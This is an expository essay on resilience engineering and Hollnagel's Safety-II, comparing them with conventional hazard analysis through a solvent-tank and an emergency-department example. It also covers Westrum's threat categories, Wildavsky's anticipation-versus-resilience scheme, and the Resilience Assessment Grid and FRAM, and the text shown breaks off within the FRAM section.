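# Resilience Engineering and Safety-II as a Response to Unanticipated Failure

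## What resilience engineering and Safety-II claim

Researchers in resilience engineering, a school of safety research that dates from the mid-2000s, study how systems keep working when events go beyond what the designers planned for. They hold that no analysis can list every way a complex system may fail, so safety also depends on adaptive capacity, which is the readiness, in place before an event, to change how the system works in response. In the 2010s, the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel put forward a version of this idea called Safety-II. He contrasts it with Safety-I, his name for the older practice of finding out what goes wrong and preventing it. Researchers have since applied these ideas to air traffic control, hospitals and large web services.

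### Hazards, hazard analysis and the safety case

A paint factory might store solvent in an outdoor tank that a lorry driver refills through a hose. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss. One hazard here is an overfilled tank, because spilled solvent gives off vapour that a spark can ignite. Hazard analysis is the systematic search, before operation, for hazards and their causes. Engineers analysing the tank might find that it could overfill if the gauge sticks or the driver misreads it, so they install a separate float that shuts off the pump automatically and build a wall around the tank that can hold a full load. A safety case then turns this work into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The factory might claim that it can store this solvent at this filling rate with an acceptable risk of fire, and support the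 claim with test records for the cut-off and a calculation of how much the wall can hold.

Suppose the purchasing department then switches to a cheaper, lighter solvent. Both floats were chosen for a denser liquid, so in the new one they ride too low or sink, and neither the gauge nor the cut-off registers a full tank. The engineers had listed the hazard but not this way it could happen, which disables the main measure and its backup together. A driver prevents the spill when he notices that the delivery has run ten minutes longer than usual and closes the valve by hand, which no procedure required.

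A more careful team might have caught the change of solvent, and the next analysis of such a tank surely will. But Hollnagel (2008), *From protection to resilience*, argues that more care does not generally let analysts foresee everything. For that, they need a system whose principles of functioning they know, which they can describe fairly quickly and without too much detail, and which does not change while they describe it. Hollnagel calls such a system tractable and considers the last condition the most important. The tank comes close to meeting all four conditions, but a hospital emergency department does not, since its patients, staff and equipment change faster than anyone can write them down. Procedures for an intractable system will always leave something out, so the people in it have to adapt them to situations that the writers did not anticipate.

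This argument shows that the description of an intractable system is incomplete, but not how much danger lies in the missing part. That danger could range from slight to serious, depending on the system.

### Where the field came from

For most of the industrial age, safety work meant keeping machinery from exploding or collapsing. According to Hollnagel, as reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 ended the belief that engineers had mastered the risks. Attention turned to the human operators, and many experts concluded that people were the unreliable part and that designers should leave them as little to do as possible.

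Researchers who watched people at work reached a different view. David Woods of Ohio State University, the other main founder of the field, had studied aviation, nuclear power, critical care and space operations, according to the university's *Woods, David*. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he cites studies of how emergency rooms reorganise as patient numbers change, up to a mass-casualty event, and of how intensive-care staff cope when their unit is full or nearly full. He also regularly cites the space shuttle's controllers, who became skilled at handling anomalies even though, he writes in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), they expected the next one to match none of those they had planned and practised for.

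Resilience engineering arose in response to space accidents. Hollnagel's preface to *Safety-II in Practice* traces the first noted use of the term to a talk that Woods gave to NASA in 2000, after three of the agency's exploration missions failed in 1999. NASA was then working under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and Woods (2022), in the slides also titled *Resilience is a Verb*, links that pressure to increasingly brittle systems in the years before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Woods later advised the Columbia investigation, according to Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021).

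The field's first symposium took place in Söderköping, Sweden, on 25–29 October 2004 (Abrahamsson 2013, *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*), sponsored by Sweden's civil aviation authority and its nuclear power inspectorate. Hollnagel, Woods and the American engineer Nancy Leveson edited the book that followed, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006). It contains 21 papers from the meeting, according to a review for the Royal Aeronautical Society (Evans 2006, *Resilience Engineering*). In their prologue, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight had dominated safety research and practice. Leveson has since disagreed with her co-editors. She rejects the label Safety-I, and in *Safety III* (2026) she calls Safety-II the opposite of a systems engineering approach.

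The book draws on two older bodies of work. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies combine interactive complexity, where failures in separate parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. He thought serious accidents were bound to happen in such systems from time to time, however well people ran them, and he proposed that society give up some of these technologies, including nuclear power. Resilience engineers share much of this diagnosis but ask what lets people cope with such systems.

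High-reliability research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied air traffic control, electricity grids and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers to learn why organisations that could have failed catastrophically many times had not. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) reports that the group found overlapping skills and backups, staff who readily reported errors, and a hierarchy that in demanding moments let whoever had the relevant information and experience make decisions. La Porte warned that these traits might be necessary but not sufficient, and the group had picked its cases for their good records. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods describe resilience engineering as a kind of action agenda for this research.

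### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel drew the contrast in 2008 under the names Theory W and Theory Z. According to Safety+Health's *Safety I and Safety II*, the present labels spread through a 2013 paper, *A Tale of Two Safeties*, and a book published the next year. They also spread through two white papers that Hollnagel co-wrote, both titled *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. The first, published in 2013 by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, applies the contrast to air traffic. The second, by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), adapts it to health care. The first four rows below condense the tables in the two white papers, and the last comes from their text and Hollnagel's 2008 article.

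| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of safety | Failures and accidents are kept to a minimum | Everyday work goes right as often as it can |
| Management principle | Respond when something happens or when a risk looks unacceptable | Keep trying to anticipate developments and events |
| View of accidents | Failures and malfunctions cause them, and investigators look for those causes | They come about in the same way as successes, so investigators first find out how the work usually goes right |
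| View of people | Mostly a liability or a hazard | A resource that makes the system flexible |
| View of variability in how people work | A threat that managers should constrain | Unavoidable and necessary; managers should watch it, dampen it where it threatens to get out of control and encourage it where it helps |

For a fixed number of operations, the definitions describe the same goal, because having the fewest failures means having the most successes. They differ in what they lead people to study. Hollnagel and his co-authors observe that if one operation in 10,000 fails, regulators, databases and investigators all concentrate on that failure, while hardly anyone examines the 9,999 successes. They add that a very safe industry soon has few failures left to count. EUROCONTROL gives 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights for 2012, or one in half a million. At that rate, an organisation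 that measures itself by accidents alone can hardly show that its latest improvement worked.

Anyone judging a safety case needs to read the table's row on management carefully, because "reactive" in the Safety-I column includes responding to risks identified in advance, as well as to accidents. Hazard analysis therefore counts as Safety-I, even though people do it before anything has happened.

Safety-I and Safety-II explain accidents differently because they make different assumptions about how systems work. According to Hollnagel, Safety-I assumes that a system can be broken down into meaningful components and that each component either works or fails. He accepts both assumptions for machines but rejects them for people and organisations, whose performance he says gets better or worse but never fails completely. On this view, an accident may result from a chance combination of ordinary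 variations. Hollnagel and colleagues give the example of a hospital where, on the same day, a nurse has a headache, staff are celebrating the wedding of a doctor's daughter, and two adjoining departments are quarrelling over resources. No component has broken, and the conditions have gone by the time investigators arrive, so they can reconstruct the causes but may have nothing to repair.

The rows on people and variability follow from this. If no procedure covers every situation, staff keep the system running by adjusting their work where procedures fall short, and managers who suppress every departure from procedure suppress those adjustments too. In an example from the health care paper, an emergency doctor would have to read and apply in full a guideline of fifty or more pages for each patient with a headache, which would leave almost no time for treatment. The paper also cites the psychologist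 Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted in 1983 that designers who try to replace the operator with automation still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

How far these claims apply depends on how tractable a system is, and the two papers disagree on this. The EUROCONTROL paper calls present-day air traffic management intractable and concludes that nobody can prescribe the work in detail except in the most trivial situations. The health care paper lists aviation, along with mining and manufacturing, among the tractable, well-engineered systems that need little adjustment. Air traffic management is only part of aviation, so both statements may be true. But Hollnagel co-wrote both papers, and neither gives outsiders a test for telling a tractable system from an intractable one.

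### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is what designers, managers and regulators believe happens, or think should happen, when people do a job, while work as done is what actually happens. EUROCONTROL traces faith in work as imagined to Frederick Taylor's scientific management of the early twentieth century, in which experts broke a task down, found the best way to do it and instructed workers to do it that way. On that view, safety improves as practice comes to match the instructions. Hollnagel holds that work as imagined and work as done always differ, and that work often succeeds because of the difference.

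Under the paint factory's written procedure, the driver watches the gauge and stops at the mark. He also knows roughly how long a delivery takes, and this knowledge saves the tank. A safety case based only on procedures would omit it, so the next manager might replace him with a driver new to the route, or with an automatic system, without noticing that this removes a protection.

But work as done is not necessarily safer. The same driver may go for coffee while the tank fills, having learnt that the cut-off always works. The white papers allow for this by tracing both failures and successes to everyday adjustments, and they attribute many accidents to short-cuts that build up under weak supervision. The gap between the two kinds of work is therefore worth an auditor's attention, but it is not in itself evidence for or against an organisation.

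### The four potentials

Hollnagel breaks resilient performance down into four abilities, now usually called the four potentials. In the article of 2008 they are, in short:

- Respond: deal with regular and irregular threats by fitting prepared responses to the conditions and resources of the moment.
- Monitor: watch the organisation's surroundings and its own performance for whatever is, or could soon become, critical.
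- Learn: draw the right lessons from experience and turn them into changes in procedures, roles or the organisation itself.
- Anticipate: look past the near future to disruptions and pressures that may come in the medium or long term.

Like Hollnagel's, Woods's list in *Resilience is a Verb* includes anticipation, readiness to respond and learning, but its fourth item is synchronisation, meaning that people in different roles and at different levels adjust to one another quickly enough to keep pace with events. A good warning system is of little use if an organisation's departments then work against each other, and Hollnagel's four headings do not cover that danger.

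### Rebound, robustness and adaptation to surprise

People use the word "resilience" in different senses, and a safety argument can shift between them without anyone noticing. Woods (2015) distinguishes four. Rebound is the return to normal after a disruption. Robustness is the capacity to absorb disturbances, usually ones the designers anticipated. Woods focuses on the other two. One, which he calls graceful extensibility, is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system to its limits, and the other is the ability to keep adapting over long periods as conditions change.

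At the tank, the second float makes the system robust against a stuck gauge. If solvent had spilled and the factory had cleaned up and refilled the next day, that would have been rebound. The driver's action at the valve was adaptation to surprise, because nobody had prepared for both floats failing together. Woods insists that surprise means more than low probability. Engineers expected a large spill to be very rare, and they still built a wall for it. They had not considered that the floats could sink, so they had not assigned that failure a probability.

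Making a system more robust can leave it worse prepared for surprise. Woods cites the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who showed in 2000 that systems optimised against known disturbances tend to be fragile against unknown ones. He extends the result to organisations, arguing that as they grow and become more interdependent, their average performance improves but large collapses make up a bigger share of their failures. He is reasoning by analogy from a physical model to hospitals and airlines, and the argument needs cases to support it.

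Woods counts carrying on with a plan as adaptive, provided that people can recognise when it no longer fits and can change it, so adaptive capacity does not require constant improvisation. An organisation must have this capacity before trouble begins, so an assessor can, at least in principle, look for it beforehand.

### A strong claim and a weak one

This literature can be read as making two quite different claims about hazard analysis. The weak form is that adaptation must complement prior analysis. Hollnagel wrote in 2008 that operational management has to complement safety by design, which he called a requirement for hardware. According to the white papers, the way ahead likewise lies "not in a replacement of Safety-I by Safety-II" but in a combination of the two, and most adverse events remain simple enough for familiar methods. An organisation that accepts the weak form does its hazard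 analysis in full and then prepares for what the analysis has missed.

The strong form of the claim is that adaptation can replace prior analysis. The founders do not put it in those words, but some of their sentences suggest it. Both white papers state that systems of the kind they discuss "cannot be decomposed in a meaningful way", that safety cannot come from imposing constraints on normal work, and that models of cause and effect cannot explain the world. Someone who took these statements literally would have no reason to do a hazard analysis, which takes a system apart and traces causes. The EUROCONTROL white paper even states that any solution based only on Safety-I thinking "will make things worse". The health care version, published two years later, changes "will" to "can".

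The weak form needs only the milder premise that analysis leaves something out and that the omitted part may include something dangerous. The tank satisfies this premise even though engineers can take it apart. The weak form is also hard to reconcile with the more sweeping premises, since familiar methods could hardly handle most adverse events if decomposition never worked.

The two forms also need different evidence. Supporting the strong form would require showing that organisations which cut back their hazard analysis and invested in adaptive capacity stayed as safe as before, against rare and severe events as well as common ones. Supporting the weak form would only require showing that, among organisations with comparable hazard analyses, those with more adaptive capacity lose less when something happens that the analysis did not list. A regulator who wants to give credit for that capacity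 also needs a way to tell before the event which organisations have it.

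## Deciding which hazards to analyse in advance

An organisation that accepts the weak form still has to decide how far to take its hazard analysis and what to leave to the people who deal with events as they arise. The founders of resilience engineering do not reject hazard analysis, although some readers think they do, and several of their sentences are easy to misread that way.

### Why people think the field rejects hazard analysis

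Hollnagel (2008) argues that safety managers have to look ahead as well as learn from experience, and anticipation is one of his four potentials. He also wants organisations to monitor and revise their risk models, which they can do only if they have already analysed their risks. His 2010 slides put this revision under the potential to monitor.

Another reason to plan, according to Woods, is that people can notice something unexpected only if they have a firm idea of what should be happening, and plans and procedures help to give them one. This matters most when the sign of trouble is that an expected change has not happened. At the paint factory, a driver who did not know how long a delivery should take would not have seen ten extra minutes of pumping as a warning.

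The misreading still has some basis in the texts. In the 2008 article, Hollnagel writes that safety management cannot "rely on error tabulation and the calculation of failure probabilities". He proposes studying how normal performance varies "rather than looking for ways in which something can fail or malfunction". In the health care white paper, which NHS England (2015) hosts, he and his co-authors want safety management to "move from" ensuring that few things go wrong to ensuring that many go right.

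A reader can take the remark about probabilities as a warning against relying on them alone, since Hollnagel writes elsewhere in the article that intractable systems cannot become acceptably safe "by precautionary measures alone". The phrase "rather than" is harder to defend because it conflicts with his own requirement that hardware designers take all practicable precautions in advance. That requirement is the better guide to his position. An auditor who finds the "rather than" sentence in a company's safety policy should ask what hazard analysis the company still does.

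### How anticipation differs from listing hazards

A hazard analysis starts from a description of the system. For the tank, the description includes a particular solvent and a filling rate, and the engineers ask which states could lead to a fire and what could cause those states. Anticipation, as Hollnagel uses the word, includes asking how the description will go out of date. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022), written for aviation, describes anticipation as thinking about which scenarios and pressures are likely in a season, place or situation; how those pressures will affect the system; how other people will react; and how the system will adapt and how that will affect safety.

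Even without a new list of component failures, someone at the factory who worked through these questions might have reasoned that rising costs would push the purchasing department towards a cheaper solvent, and then asked which safety measures depended on the old one. They might also have guessed that drivers who learn to trust the cut-off will stop watching the gauge.

Hollnagel's slides *From regular threats to unexampled events* (2008) describe a launch that failed because of routine maintenance. On 21 November 1960, a Redstone rocket carrying an uncrewed Mercury capsule rose a few inches, then its engine shut down and it settled back on the launch pad. A cable with a plug at its end connected the rocket to the pad. After every launch, technicians cut back the burned wire and refitted the connector, so the cable grew shorter each time. On that day it pulled out before the control cables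 did, which opened an unintended path for electric current. Each part could have passed an individual check, but asking what twenty such repairs would do to the cable might have revealed the problem. Leveson has developed a method of hazard analysis that covers accidents in which every component works as intended, so analysts need not leave all such cases to adaptation.

The launch team also had to respond to the failure before it knew why the engine had stopped. It knew what made the rocket dangerous, so it kept the area clear for 28 hours, until the batteries had run down and the liquid oxygen had evaporated.

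Hollnagel and Woods use "anticipate" slightly differently. Hollnagel applies it only to the medium and long term, while Woods means seeing signs of developing trouble early enough to begin adapting, which may be minutes ahead. An organisation could be good at one and poor at the other, so a claim that it "anticipates well" should specify a time span.

Anticipation also has no natural stopping point. Analysts can show that they have gone through every part or step a set method covers, but not that they have considered every future pressure. An auditor can find out who does the anticipating, how often, and what the organisation has changed as a result, but rating the quality of that work is harder.

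### Westrum's three kinds of threat

The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted threats by how predictable they are, how badly they could disrupt the system, and whether they come from inside or outside it. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (2017) and Hollnagel's slides both set out the three categories that resulted:

- Regular threats happen often enough for an organisation to develop a standard response. Hollnagel's example is a medication error that affects a single patient. Organisations can afford to prepare for these.
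- Irregular threats are one-off events that people can imagine, but so many different ones are possible that nobody can afford a standard response to each. The explosion aboard Apollo 13 is the usual example, and the response has to include improvisation.
- Unexampled events go beyond the collective experience of the people who have to respond. Hollnagel lists Chernobyl, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the subprime mortgage crisis. Responders have to organise themselves, work out what is happening and devise a series of measures.

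Hollnagel assigns regular threats to the potential to respond, and irregular threats, "possibly even the unexampled events", to the potential to anticipate.

A threat's category depends on who is classifying it. A threat that is regular for a large city hospital may be irregular for a rural one, and an event that one department finds unimaginable may be ordinary to a specialist elsewhere. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority also cites the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir's 1986 distinction between situational and fundamental surprises. A situational surprise fits people's picture of the world, so they may avert it by watching the right signals, whereas a fundamental surprise contradicts that picture, so nobody has thought to watch for it.

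Some risk analysts include unexampled events in their calculations. In *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* (PRA is probabilistic risk analysis), Epstein imagines a curve on which each point is an event, plotted by its probability and the number of deaths it would cause, with unexampled events in the far tail. But he supposes that analysts have first assembled all the events "by some black art", and a curve drawn from a real list omits any event that nobody thought of.

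According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, a 2005 NASA report based on voluntary reports from people in aviation found that flight crews handled over 86 per cent of "textbook" emergencies well, meaning those with a checklist, but only about 7 per cent of the others. The Authority concludes that how much an event disrupts depends much more on whether anyone anticipated it than on how severe it is. The figures suggest this but cannot establish it, because voluntary reports are not a representative sample. Emergencies without a checklist may also be harder in themselves, so writing more checklists would probably not close the whole gap.

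### When to anticipate and when to rely on resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how whole societies should divide their effort between anticipation and resilience. He defined anticipation as predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and called it "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*). He defined resilience as coping with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared. Hollnagel treats anticipation as part of resilience rather than the alternative to it, so a reader who applies Wildavsky's definitions to Hollnagel will wrongly conclude that more resilience must mean less analysis.

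Wildavsky's choice depends on how predictable change is and how much people know about what to do. De Bruijne (2010), in *What exactly is resilience?*, reproduces his scheme:

| | People know a lot about what to do | People know little about what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Change is highly predictable | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| Change is hard to predict | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

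Only one of the four combinations favours anticipation outright. Wildavsky (1979) had explained why years earlier in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need to respond to the one that happens. It also concentrates its response in a few large organisations, which are likely to be wrong together. He still wanted some anticipation, because leaving everything to resilience "would overload capability for response". He proposed to guard only against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and to counter the rest as they occurred.

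Two things limit how far a single organisation can use this advice. Wildavsky was arguing against people who wanted proof of safety before allowing new technology, including nuclear power, and he had in mind a society in which many firms try different things and some fail. One hospital or chemical plant cannot spread its errors in that way. The scheme also does not account for severity. A danger that is hard to predict and poorly understood falls under "resilience" even if it would destroy the organisation, although resilience in Wildavsky's sense depends on someone surviving to recover.

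*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a condition under which anticipation is necessary. A society that thinks itself so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover" rather than only react to those it can overcome. Wildavsky doubted that modern societies were as fragile as people feared, but his doubt is about how often this condition holds, and an assessor can still ask whether it holds for a particular system.

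It makes sense for an organisation to ask first which losses it could not recover from. It should analyse how those losses might come about, however unlikely they seem. How much effort it spends on other hazards can then depend on how predictable they are and how much is known about them.

### Two attitudes to plans

Woods contrasts two ways an organisation can treat the plans it makes from its hazard analysis. Under "plan and conform", senior staff write detailed plans and the people doing the work follow them. If something disrupts a plan, senior staff revise it and issue new instructions, and after an incident they look for the person who departed from the rules. Under "plan and revise", people use the plan as a starting point and stay ready to change it, while senior staff guide them on which goals come first. Woods says an organisation needs both planning and revising, and that trouble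 comes from relying too much on the plan.

Woods says that "plan and conform" rests on three assumptions. The first is that planners can identify challenges clearly enough to write contingency plans for them. The second is that challenges to the plans are fairly rare. The third is that when a challenge does go beyond the plans, it develops clearly and slowly enough for people at the top to devise a new plan and put it into effect. Organisations that think their world is stable also tend to believe that staff will easily recognise when a plan no longer fits, that more analysis can deal with new dependencies between systems, and that the effects of a surprise will stay in one place. Woods considers these beliefs rarely true.

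An assessor can check these conditions one at a time for a particular system. The paint factory satisfies several of them, since its equipment is simple and surprises are rare. It does not meet the condition on speed, because no manager could have rewritten the procedure in the minutes before the solvent overflowed. Even a tractable system may therefore need someone on the spot with the authority to depart from the plan.

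Woods goes too far when he calls the assumption that a plan fits the world "guaranteed to be wrong in the future". He adds that the timing depends on how fast things change, but he gives no date, so the claim is little help to someone dividing a budget. A factory that changes its process once in twenty years can reasonably rely on its analysis for longer than a web company that changes its software every day.

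His contrast suggests that hazard analysis would be easier to revise if it recorded the conditions that each safety measure depends on. If the tank's file had noted that both floats need a liquid above a certain density, the purchasing department could have seen that the new solvent was not dense enough. Woods also advises organisations to study how staff fill the gaps in their plans, since those gaps show where the plans no longer fit. Managers can study an adaptation without approving it, but if they punish every departure from the plan, staff will hide what they do.

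### Three events in an emergency department

Suppose a hospital is deciding what its emergency department should work out in advance for crowding, a mass-casualty event and a patient with an unknown pathogen.

Crowding is a regular threat. It happens most winters, the department has years of records, and staff know what relieves it. Wildavsky recommends anticipation under these conditions. The department can analyse in detail how crowding harms people, for example when a waiting patient gets worse and nobody rechecks him. It can then set triggers. Once a certain number of patients are waiting for a bed, the nurse in charge calls in another doctor, the wards take patients early, and someone rechecks everyone in the waiting room each hour. Staff still choose which patients to move. If a neighbouring hospital plans to close next year, anticipation in Hollnagel's sense becomes relevant, because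 arrivals may then exceed anything in the records.

A mass-casualty event is an irregular threat. The department knows that one may come but not whether it will be a coach crash, a fire or a shooting, and it cannot plan separately for each. It can prepare what nearly all of them require, including a person in command, a way to call in off-duty staff, a method of sorting the injured by urgency, and somewhere to put existing patients. Exercises should vary the scenario so that staff practise combining these pieces. Woods reports that when events exceed contingency plans, later reviews often find that the plans had little to do with the difficulties staff faced. Dekker's *From threat and error management to resilience* similarly argues that trainers cannot prepare flight crews for every variation, so training should give crews confidence that they can meet problems nobody has yet specified.

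Some hazards are still worth analysing individually. Casualties covered in a toxic chemical could disable the emergency department staff who treat them, and the department cannot adapt without staff. It should therefore plan in advance how to decontaminate people outside the entrance.

The unknown pathogen comes closest to an unexampled event, but the department does know something about it. Seth Baum, in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, points out that neither risk analysis nor resilience analysis works for a threat about which people know nothing, but that some information is often available. Venetians during the Black Death knew that something was spreading a disease, but not that it was a bacterium.

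The department can likewise analyse the hazard of an infectious patient sitting among other people before anyone suspects an infection, without knowing the cause. The wall around the solvent tank works the same way, since it holds a spill whatever caused it. The department can keep protective equipment, isolate anyone with an unexplained fever, record who shared a room with the patient, and let the nurse in charge close an area without asking permission. Doctors can decide on treatment, the length of isolation and when to ease precautions once they know more. Precautions should start strict and be relaxed later, because an outbreak among staff could shut the department.

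Departments need to repeat this sorting. A hospital that went through the covid-19 pandemic now has experience and procedures that it lacked in 2019 for handling a new respiratory virus.

### Analysing the familiar to excess

Organisations tend to analyse familiar hazards because these come with records, established methods and results that an auditor can check. The emergency department might revise its crowding plan for the tenth time when nobody has ever tested whether the call-out list for a mass-casualty event works at three in the morning. As Wildavsky warned, the hours and money spent this way are no longer available for anything else.

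Several signs point to this error. New entries in the hazard list are variants of old ones. The latest round of analysis led to no change in equipment, staffing or procedure. Most incidents that staff deal with are either missing from the list or covered by a plan that staff found useless and set aside.

A familiar hazard can still be worth analysing. A nuclear plant has good reason to keep studying the loss of reactor cooling, because the consequences are so severe and changes to the plant can create new ways for it to happen. An assessor should consider what the last analysis found, what another could plausibly find, and how much harm the hazard could do.

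### Calling a foreseeable hazard a surprise

On 3 September 2005, days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, said that the combination of catastrophes had "exceeded the foresight of the planners, and maybe anybody's foresight". In his slides, Hollnagel sets this remark beside a June 2002 series in the *Times-Picayune*, the city's newspaper, which warned that a direct hit on south Louisiana by a major hurricane was "only a matter of time". The main thing the planners did not know was when it would happen. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, Jean Pariès of the French firm Dédale distinguishes between not knowing when a known phenomenon will strike, as with earthquakes, not knowing why it happens, and not knowing that it exists. Planners can still analyse a hazard in advance if only its date is unknown.

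An assessor who is told that an event was unforeseeable should look for documents written before it. A warning from staff, a similar accident elsewhere, or a proposal for protection that managers rejected as too expensive would count against the claim. If the event is described as a "perfect storm", evidence that someone had already listed each of the hazards that combined to cause it would also count against the claim.

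Hindsight can make this test unfair, because a warning that came true stands out from the many that did not. Wildavsky argued that people facing many supposed dangers cannot tell beforehand which are real. A single old memo therefore proves little. The case is stronger when the warning came from people with relevant knowledge, the possible loss was severe, and an affordable precaution existed at the time.

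The sunken floats in the solvent tank largely meet this test. They surprised the engineers, but suppliers routinely provide a solvent's density, and comparing it with the floats' rating would have taken minutes. The driver did adapt, and the factory was lucky to have him. If the safety case cites his action as evidence of adaptive capacity, it should also record that the factory needed it only because nobody had checked the floats against the new solvent.

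## Rating how well an organisation responds, monitors, learns and anticipates

One alert driver does not show that the paint factory would cope with its next surprise, when someone else may be at the valve. Hollnagel developed two tools that can help an assessor judge this in advance. With the Resilience Assessment Grid, people who know an organisation rate it on each of the four potentials. With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, or FRAM, analysts map how people do a piece of work and how ordinary variations in it might combine.

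Neither tool measures resilience itself. Hollnagel regards resilience as something a system does rather than has, and his epilogue to *Resilience Engineering in Practice* concludes that counting accidents or incidents cannot measure it. The grid rates only the potential for resilient performance, and an organisation may have that potential and still fail in an actual event.

### Choosing the questions

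The grid has a set of questions for each potential. Hollnagel's *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (2010), which still called the method the Resilience Analysis Grid, offers some general questions to start from. EUROCONTROL's *The Systemic Potentials Management* (2021), which he co-wrote, renames the method again and gives a longer list of statements that people can agree or disagree with. The table paraphrases one example of each kind.

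| Potential | Question from 2010 | Statement from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | How fast can the organisation respond, and how long can it keep the response going? | We regularly review the set of events we have responses for |
| Monitor | How does the organisation establish that its indicators are valid? | Staff can understand the indicators without further interpretation |
| Learn | Does the organisation learn from successes as well as failures? | The delay between a report and its lessons is acceptable |
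| Anticipate | How many years ahead does the organisation look? | We share information about future events within the organisation |

Organisations have to adapt these questions before using them, as Hollnagel's *Safety-II in Practice* also warns. A study of hospital wards, *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid*, found the original questions high-level and abstract. Hollnagel (2017) wants each question to address a detail worth assessing, be relevant to the organisation, and produce an answer that helps someone decide what to improve. EUROCONTROL gives the example of the statement "The organisation learns from reported events." If staff disagree with it, managers know that something is wrong but not what to change. The remedy is much clearer when staff disagree with a statement that they have enough resources to write reports.

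EUROCONTROL also separates foreground questions, which an organisation asks repeatedly, from background questions, which it asks once. One background question is how the organisation chose the events it prepares for. The choice may come from a risk assessment, a regulator's requirement or tradition. This matters to a regulator because a department can be fast and well staffed for every event on its list even if nobody has compared the list with the department's hazard analysis.

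Some questions have little to do with safety. Hollnagel (2020) reproduces the monitoring items that Sekeľová and Lališ wrote for the production of aircraft components, one of which is about using data to define commercial impact. In its paper, EUROCONTROL counts the ability to seize opportunities as part of resilient performance and expects resilience eventually to separate from safety altogether. A company could therefore earn a high score for adapting quickly to its customers, so an assessor should read the questions before looking at the scores.

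### Rating the answers and repeating the exercise

In 2010 Hollnagel suggested starting with a rough rating of each potential on a six-step scale from "excellent" to "missing". Respondents rate how the organisation typically works, without scoring its recent accidents. For a detailed assessment, they answer the separate questions, either with yes or no or on a graded scale. Organisations can then plot the answers from 0 to 5 on a radar chart with one spoke for each question. Hollnagel calls the shape formed by joining the points a profile.

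EUROCONTROL recommends a fairly small group of respondents who work directly with the functions in question. The group should stay the same from one round to the next, so that a change in the scores reflects a change in the organisation. People in other roles, or outside experts, can help check for bias.

Many organisations could repeat the questions every three to six months. The paper compares this with time-lapse photography, because a series of profiles shows changes that are too slow for people inside the organisation to notice. An air traffic centre introducing new automation, for example, would start asking the questions when staff training begins and ideally continue for a couple of years. Managers can also draw a target profile, with higher targets for some questions than others, and see how far the current profile falls short.

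### Why the average hides a weak potential

Suppose an emergency department scores 4 for responding, 3 for monitoring, 3 for learning and 1 for anticipating. Its average is 2.75, which looks middling. A second department that scores 3, 3, 3 and 2 has the same average. The first department would also keep its average if it stopped anticipating altogether, scoring 0, and raised its response score to 5.

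Hollnagel does not accept that strength in one potential can make up for weakness in another, as an average would allow. In his 2010 slides, he states that a system lacking any of the four abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others. He does not want them all to be equal, however. A fire brigade needs to respond more than it needs to anticipate, while a sales organisation may need both equally.

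How much the 1 matters therefore depends on what is about to change. If the neighbouring hospital closes, it matters a great deal. The department earned its 4 for responding with its current staff, triggers for calling in more doctors and number of patients. Nobody has asked how the closure would affect any of these, so the 4 may not last. The potentials all depend on one another in this way, and EUROCONTROL advises against trying to improve them one at a time.

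Averages cause the same problem within a single potential. Ten questions about responding could produce three scores of 5, six of 4 and one of 1, which average exactly 4. If the 1 is for how long staff can sustain a response, the department may handle a coach crash well but fail on the second day of an epidemic. Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has established. An assessor should ask for the individual answers and look at the lowest first.

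Hollnagel suggests that such lopsided profiles are common. He writes that all organisations put some effort into responding and many into learning, but fewer keep up their monitoring, especially after a long stable period, and very few make a serious effort to anticipate. He gives no figures, but his ranking is a reasonable guess about where an assessor will find the low scores.

### Modelling how ordinary variations combine

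The grid collects opinions about an organisation's abilities. To judge whether the department monitors the right things, an assessor also needs a description of the work, which Hollnagel's FRAM method can produce. According to *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), he first published it in 2004 as a model of accidents, and its users later applied it to work in general.

A FRAM model consists of functions, which are the activities needed to get the work done, and the analyst describes each function by up to six aspects. For instance, the emergency department's crowding plan requires someone to recheck everyone in the waiting room each hour. A small invented model of this plan could have four functions: triage new patients, recheck waiting patients, take patients to the wards, and treat patients. The table describes the function of rechecking waiting patients.

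| Aspect | What it records | For "recheck waiting patients" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The nurse in charge calls a round |
| Output | What the function produces | An updated urgency level for each patient |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The patient's name is on the waiting list |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | A free nurse |
| Control | What guides the function | The plan's list of warning signs |
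| Time | When it happens or how long it takes | Every hour, on the hour |

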